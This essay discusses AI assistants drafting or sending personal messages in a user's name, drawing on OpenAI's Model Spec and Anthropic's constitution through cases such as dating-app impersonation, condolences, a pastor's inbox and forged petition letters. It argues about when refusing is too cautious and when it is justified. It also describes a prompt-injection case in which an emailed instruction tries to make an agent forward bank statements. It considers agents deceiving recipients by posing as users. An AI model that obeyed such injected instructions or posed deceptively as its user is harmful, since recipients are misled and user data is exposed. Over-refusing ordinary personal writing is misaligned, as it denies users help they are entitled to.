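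Suppose Tom tells his agent to answer the women he has matched with on a dating app. By default, the agent shouldn't mislead them about who is writing. If Tom adds "write as me, and don't mention AI", that default no longer applies. Tom, who benefits from the deception, can see this change, but the women can't.

Other rules limit what Tom can authorise. OpenAI tells its models to stay within the applicable law, so in the EU an agent that chats with his matches should identify itself as an AI even if Tom objects. OpenAI also warns that users who mislead others with its models' output may be breaking its usage policies, and that it may act against their accounts. But a match who doesn't know about the agent is unlikely to report Tom.

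Recipients can't give the agent orders either. Suppose Daniel writes to Ruth, "Please don't let an AI answer this." His email reaches her agent as tool output, which OpenAI's models should treat as information, not as a command, unless the user has given it authority. Otherwise a stranger could get Ruth's bank statements by emailing her agent and telling it to forward them. But models should also consider third parties' preferences when they interpret an instruction, so the agent could reasonably stop and show Ruth what Daniel wrote.

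OpenAI is stricter about politics. A model may write a speech for a candidate if the speech is meant for a broad audience, but no user can have it write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The company's usage policies also prohibit campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That definition doesn't cover one resident's letter about a bus route, but the ban seems to rule out the agents that texted voters before the midterms, if any of them ran on OpenAI's models.

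### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes a similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it wrote mainly for its model Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution forbids Claude to deceive anyone into thinking they are talking with a person, a rule the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude must also never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, because a user who sets up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human already knows that an AI is playing the part.

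Suppose Ruth's agent runs on Claude and Daniel asks it, "Ruth, is this really you?" He clearly wants to know, but he isn't the user, so the wording of the rule against denying being an AI doesn't quite cover him, though Anthropic's reason for valuing honesty does. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company argues that as AI systems gain influence, people need to be able to trust what an AI tells them, including what it says about itself. It would be strange if that applied to Daniel only when he was the user.

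The rule is about conversations, so it applies less to drafts. If Ruth copies a paragraph from Claude into an email to Daniel and signs it, Daniel isn't talking with Claude, and Claude hasn't told him anything. Whether the email misleads him depends on Ruth.

### The Valentine's card

None of these rules settles whether an assistant should write the groom's vows. The closest example in OpenAI's document is a request for help with a Valentine's card to the user's husband. The model should ask whether the card should be romantic or funny, and whether to mention any particular memories or qualities of his. OpenAI's example of a bad answer is a finished card that begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" and could be about any marriage.

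OpenAI objects to the finished card because it is generic and unhelpful, and doesn't discuss what the husband might think of it. Answering the questions still has the useful side effect of making the user remember something about him. But under another OpenAI guideline, models should prefer a complete email to one that leaves the user with more work. That makes sense for an email about parking, but a bride hopes her partner will do some of the work of writing the vows.

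OpenAI also lets a model raise a concern, but mainly for the user's sake. In its example, a user who is fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter for the next day. The model's memory includes the user's plan to save for a home, so it points out that quitting without another job could delay the purchase. It should do this briefly and then respect the user's decision. A concern about Daniel's feelings may not qualify, although Ruth often has a stake in them too, because she will meet him in the corridor.

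Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of its rules as possible with a small number of examples. Results are broken down by section of the Model Spec, but no section is devoted to messages in a user's name, so a high score wouldn't show whether a model would pose as a pastor when answering a parishioner. Researchers could test that directly and cheaply by giving several models the same request, varying whether the user will read the replies and whether the recipient asks who is writing, and counting how often each model poses as the user.

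### From writing it to refusing

An assistant has options besides writing the message or refusing, but for most requests, including many personal ones, it should just write what the user wants. If a user asks for a note thanking her aunt for a scarf she dislikes, the assistant doesn't need to discuss sincerity with her. People have long written such notes, and the aunt probably wants to know that the parcel arrived and that her niece is grateful.

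If the message needs something only the user can supply, the assistant can ask for it first. It might ask Ruth, "What would you like Daniel to know?" She may answer that she never met his mother but that he was always bringing in tomatoes from her garden. After that one question, the assistant can write a note that includes something Ruth noticed.

Even when the assistant has permission to send messages, it can leave a draft for the user to send. This gives Ruth a reason to look at the note, though she may still send it without reading it. If she wants the assistant to send a message she hasn't read, it can include one of the forms of disclosure discussed earlier.

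The assistant can also mention a concern once and then do as the user decides. If Ruth asked it to keep Daniel company by email for the evening, it could write, "Daniel may bring this up at work tomorrow. Would you like to answer him yourself?" It would then be raising something she may not have considered, without accusing her of anything.

Declining one part of a request is often better than declining all of it. The assistant could write Ruth's condolences but refuse to make up a meeting with Daniel's mother. OpenAI prefers this kind of partial help and doesn't want refusals to be preachy. A full refusal makes sense when nothing acceptable is left, for instance if Ruth wanted to send Daniel a message that appeared to come from his sister. Even then, the assistant shouldn't contact Daniel to warn him. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of morality, and an agent that wrote to people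 behind its user's back would cause the problem it was trying to prevent.

### Six questions about the message

The following procedure for choosing among these responses is a proposal that draws on the arguments in earlier sections. No developer has adopted it.

| Question | What to do if the answer raises a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the message use anyone else's name? | Decline that part unless the person has agreed to the message |
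| Does the user hold the view or feeling? | Ask what they think or feel, and write that |
| Will the user read it before it goes? | Leave it as a draft, or disclose that the user hasn't read it |
| Would the recipient object if they knew? | Mention this once, and don't pose as the user to someone who is relying on it |
| How many messages are there? | Show the user who will get them, and don't disguise a mass mailing as separate letters |
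| Can the user undo it? | If not, get approval before sending |

The question about other people's names comes first because its answer alone can settle the matter. If Ruth has no right to sign for her neighbour, the assistant shouldn't add the neighbour's name, even if she sincerely opposes the bus cut and has read the letter carefully. The questions about feeling and reading help the assistant judge whether she can adopt the words as her own. The assistant needs to be more careful when there are more messages or they are harder to undo. An awkward birthday message is a much bigger mistake when it goes to 300 contacts, including the recently bereaved, than when it goes to one person.

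An assistant can't read the user's mind, but it shouldn't question the user about every item in the table either. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions just to decide whether to refuse. But an assistant can ask "What do you want to tell her?", as anyone helping with a letter might. A detailed answer gives it better material, and if the user says "I don't know, something nice", it can offer a short, plain message that doesn't claim much.

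An assistant will find it hardest to judge whether the recipient would object. It has usually never dealt with the recipient, and the participants in Guo and colleagues' study agreed little more often than chance about which messages were acceptable. The user normally knows more about the recipient. Sarah Newman offers a useful test in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News: would you be comfortable telling your partner that you had used AI for your wedding vows? Someone who wouldn't be comfortable probably expects their partner to mind.

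Newman's answer to such discomfort is to avoid using AI, but there are often other remedies. The groom might feel fine telling his bride that an assistant asked him questions and he wrote the vows himself. Comfort is also an imperfect guide, as the earlier examples of a thoughtless groom and an anxious one showed. A better question for an assistant to ask is "How do you think she'd feel if she found out?", because it makes him consider her reaction as well as his own. The test is about the recipient, so it doesn't protect neighbours whose names someone uses for letters to the council.

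### A break-up text and a condolence

Suppose Ruth has been on three dates with Tom and asks an assistant to write a text ending things. It will be in her own name, she means it, and she will read it before sending it. Tom would probably rather get a clear message than silence. The assistant should write the text, perhaps after asking whether she wants to give a reason, and leave her to send it. It shouldn't invent a kinder reason or add "maybe in the future" to soften the rejection.

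The assistant also doesn't need to judge Ruth's decision. When a user asks whether to leave a partner, OpenAI wants its models to help the person think, not to answer for them, and Ruth hasn't asked whether she should leave. If she had written three furious messages about a quarrel and then demanded a break-up text at one in the morning, the assistant could reasonably give her the text and add, "You might want to read this again in the morning before you send it."

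After six years together, Tom would expect a conversation. The assistant could still help with the text but might add, "He'll probably want to ask you why. Would it help to work out what you'd say?" If Ruth has mentioned that she is afraid of him, this suggestion could be dangerous. The assistant should then help her choose a safe time and place, and send nothing until she tells it to.

Translating a condolence is an easier case. Suppose Marta, another of Daniel's colleagues, writes him three sentences of sympathy in Polish and asks the assistant to put them into English. The sympathy and the content are hers, the message is in her name, and its only recipient, Daniel, is unlikely to object to a translation. The assistant should translate it without raising a concern. A warning about authenticity would be insulting, since colleagues who grew up speaking English could write to Daniel without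 getting one.

The risk is that the assistant does too much. When OpenAI's models translate or edit a text, they shouldn't change anything the user didn't ask them to change. Marta's message should stay at three plain sentences, with no added line about cherished memories. If she wrote that she would light a candle for Daniel's mother, the assistant should keep that detail and could explain how it is likely to sound to him. It could also translate the English back into Polish so that she can check the meaning before she approves the message.

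If Marta asks whether a message she wrote in slightly clumsy English is good enough, the best answer may be yes. Newman also told the Associated Press that personal messages don't need to be perfect and that their imperfections are part of what makes them endearing. An assistant could correct a word that Daniel might misunderstand and leave the rest alone. This may be difficult for assistants, because they usually make changes when users ask for corrections.

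### Speaking for someone who is asleep or busy

Tom goes to bed with 40 matches on a dating app and tells his agent, "Keep them all talking until morning, and write as me." He may be interested in some of these women, but he can't react to what they write while he's asleep. He won't read the agent's messages before they are sent, and he can't take them back afterwards. Many of the women would object. In the survey of Fledge.Love users, only about 12% said they would definitely engage with someone else's agent, and that was when they knew it was an agent.

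The assistant should decline to pose as Tom but can still do most of the tedious work. By breakfast it could sort the messages, note who asked what, and suggest a reply to each woman he wants to answer. It might tell him, "I can have drafts ready when you wake up, but I won't chat with people as though I were you." If the app allows agents, it could also write openly as Tom's agent to the women who have said they accept agents. An automatic message that he is asleep and will answer tomorrow wouldn't need any of these precautions.

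This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which lets Tom's explicit instruction override the model's default honesty. A defender of that rule could argue that people should be free to use a tool in ways its maker dislikes. That is a good reason to let Tom have a vulgar dating profile or terrible jokes, which mainly embarrass him, but a weaker reason to let him decide what 40 other people may know about who is talking to them.

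A pastor who asks an agent to answer his congregation's messages has a better excuse. Suppose he gets 60 messages a week, 45 of them about service times, hall bookings and the flower rota. The agent can answer those under the church's name without harming anyone. The other 15 come from people who are ill, grieving, ashamed or angry with him. They are writing to their pastor, and if a reply comes in his name, they will believe he knows what they told him.

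Here too, the assistant should decline one part of the request. It could answer, "I'll deal with the bookings, but I'd like to pass personal messages to you, because people will assume you've read them." It can put the 15 messages in order of urgency and draft replies for the pastor to correct. If a sender may be in danger, it should alert him at once and tell the sender how to reach emergency help, making clear that it is an AI.

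The agent also has to keep what one person confides out of its replies to others, because most of the secrets in a parish inbox belong to people other than the user. If a parishioner has confided that her marriage is failing, the agent mustn't use that fact when it drafts a reply to her husband. OpenAI tells its models to treat private content from their users as confidential by default, and to consider whether the request covers the disclosure before sending such content to anyone else.

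### Five hundred letters

Ruth is sure that everyone on her mother's bus route opposes the council's plan to cut it. She gives her assistant a list of residents and asks for 500 letters, each in a different style and signed with a neighbour's name. She may be right about what the neighbours think, but they haven't seen the letters, and some might rather spend the money on the school.

The assistant should refuse to write the letters. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines to help with the signature and explains how to appeal the insurer's decision. In both cases, the user's aim is acceptable, and so is most of the help they need. OpenAI's ban on lobbying might also apply to the letters, although they concern a bus route rather than a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

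Ruth's assistant could reply, "I can't sign for your neighbours, but I can help you write a letter that they can change and send themselves." It could also check the timetable, find out when the council meets, and write a notice for the bus shelter. If each neighbour opens the letter and sends it from their own account, the assistant doesn't have to rely on Ruth's word that they agreed. She may end up with 60 letters instead of 500, each from someone who cared enough to send it.

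Even if all 500 neighbours agreed, so that nothing was forged, the different styles would still serve only to make an organised campaign look spontaneous. The assistant could ask neighbours for their own reasons and help them write about those. If they have nothing to add, a petition with 500 names would give the council the same information more honestly and with much less to read.

### Is it paternalistic to mention a concern?

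Adults don't usually want software to comment on their love lives. An assistant that tells Ruth to wait until morning before sending her break-up text comes close to paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. She may have been thinking about leaving for months. The assistant has seen only one evening's messages and could easily assume she is acting on a passing mood.

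Concern for the recipient is not usually seen as paternalistic. If the assistant objects to posing as Tom, it does so mainly to protect the women he would deceive, and people don't normally call it paternalistic to refuse to help deceive others. But a remark can be irritating without being paternalistic. OpenAI counts it as a failure if a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan opens with ethical questions, even though tobacco harms people other than the user. An assistant that delayed writing a birthday card to discuss authenticity would be much harder to defend.

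A friend who tells Ruth to phone Daniel is giving one person's advice, and another friend may disagree. But an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would give the same advice to people whose customs differ widely. A phone call in the week of a funeral is kind in some families and intrusive in others. The assistant should therefore be slow to tell people what a good son or a good friend would do.

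These are reasons to keep such remarks rare and factual. The most useful ones tell the user something they may have missed, for example that Daniel has asked a question about Ruth's father, or that a message is about to go to 300 people. Ruth can weigh that information by her own standards. If she goes ahead, the assistant should drop the subject and not raise it again with the next condolence. Users who see a warning on every personal message will soon ignore them all, just as they click through every request for approval.

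An assistant also shouldn't try to make users feel bad. Danielle Hass, whose experiments found that people felt guilty about using AI for heartfelt messages, told the Associated Press that she is glad they do, because guilt helps people notice when they are wronging each other. That may be true of guilt that arises on its own. But if an assistant tried to cause guilt, careless users would ignore it and scrupulous users would suffer most, including people with dyslexia or writing in a second language who have done nothing wrong.

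### Won't users just go to another tool?

If Tom's assistant refuses to flirt for him overnight, he can look for an app that will. That app may not ask him any questions or leave him drafts for the morning, so the women he talks to would be no better off. On this view, the only effect of refusing is that the assistant's developer would lose a customer.

That is partly right, and a good argument against refusing too often. If an assistant wouldn't write condolences at all, some users would get them from a tool that produces a polished note without asking what they remember, and others would send nothing. Daniel would be better served by an assistant that helped Ruth and asked her about the tomatoes. Most requests for help with personal messages are harmless, so an assistant that refused whenever a subject was intimate or religious would do more harm than good.

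But not everyone who is refused goes elsewhere. Tom would have to find another app, pay for it and trust it with his dating account and messages. Some people would accept the drafts because that is easier. If 100 users asked for overnight impersonation and 80 of them switched apps, the matches of the other 20 would still be spared it. Nobody can assume that almost all users would switch until someone measures it, and fewer probably do when the assistant offers a useful alternative.

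Refusing can also be right when it won't change the outcome. A clerk can rightly refuse to forge 500 signatures even if another clerk will do it. This argument is strong for forgery and for posing as a pastor to someone in distress, because the assistant would be carrying out the deception itself. It is much weaker for a love letter that the user will read, sign and send, because the assistant is only helping with words that the user can still reject.

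Competition is the more serious difficulty, because recipients have no part in it. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models a lot of freedom, and trusts that those with overly restrictive rules for their users will do worse in an open market. That gives users some protection against overly restrictive assistants. But Daniel isn't a customer of the company behind Ruth's agent, so he can't switch to another agent if hers misleads him. A company that protects him may lose business to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to protect him.
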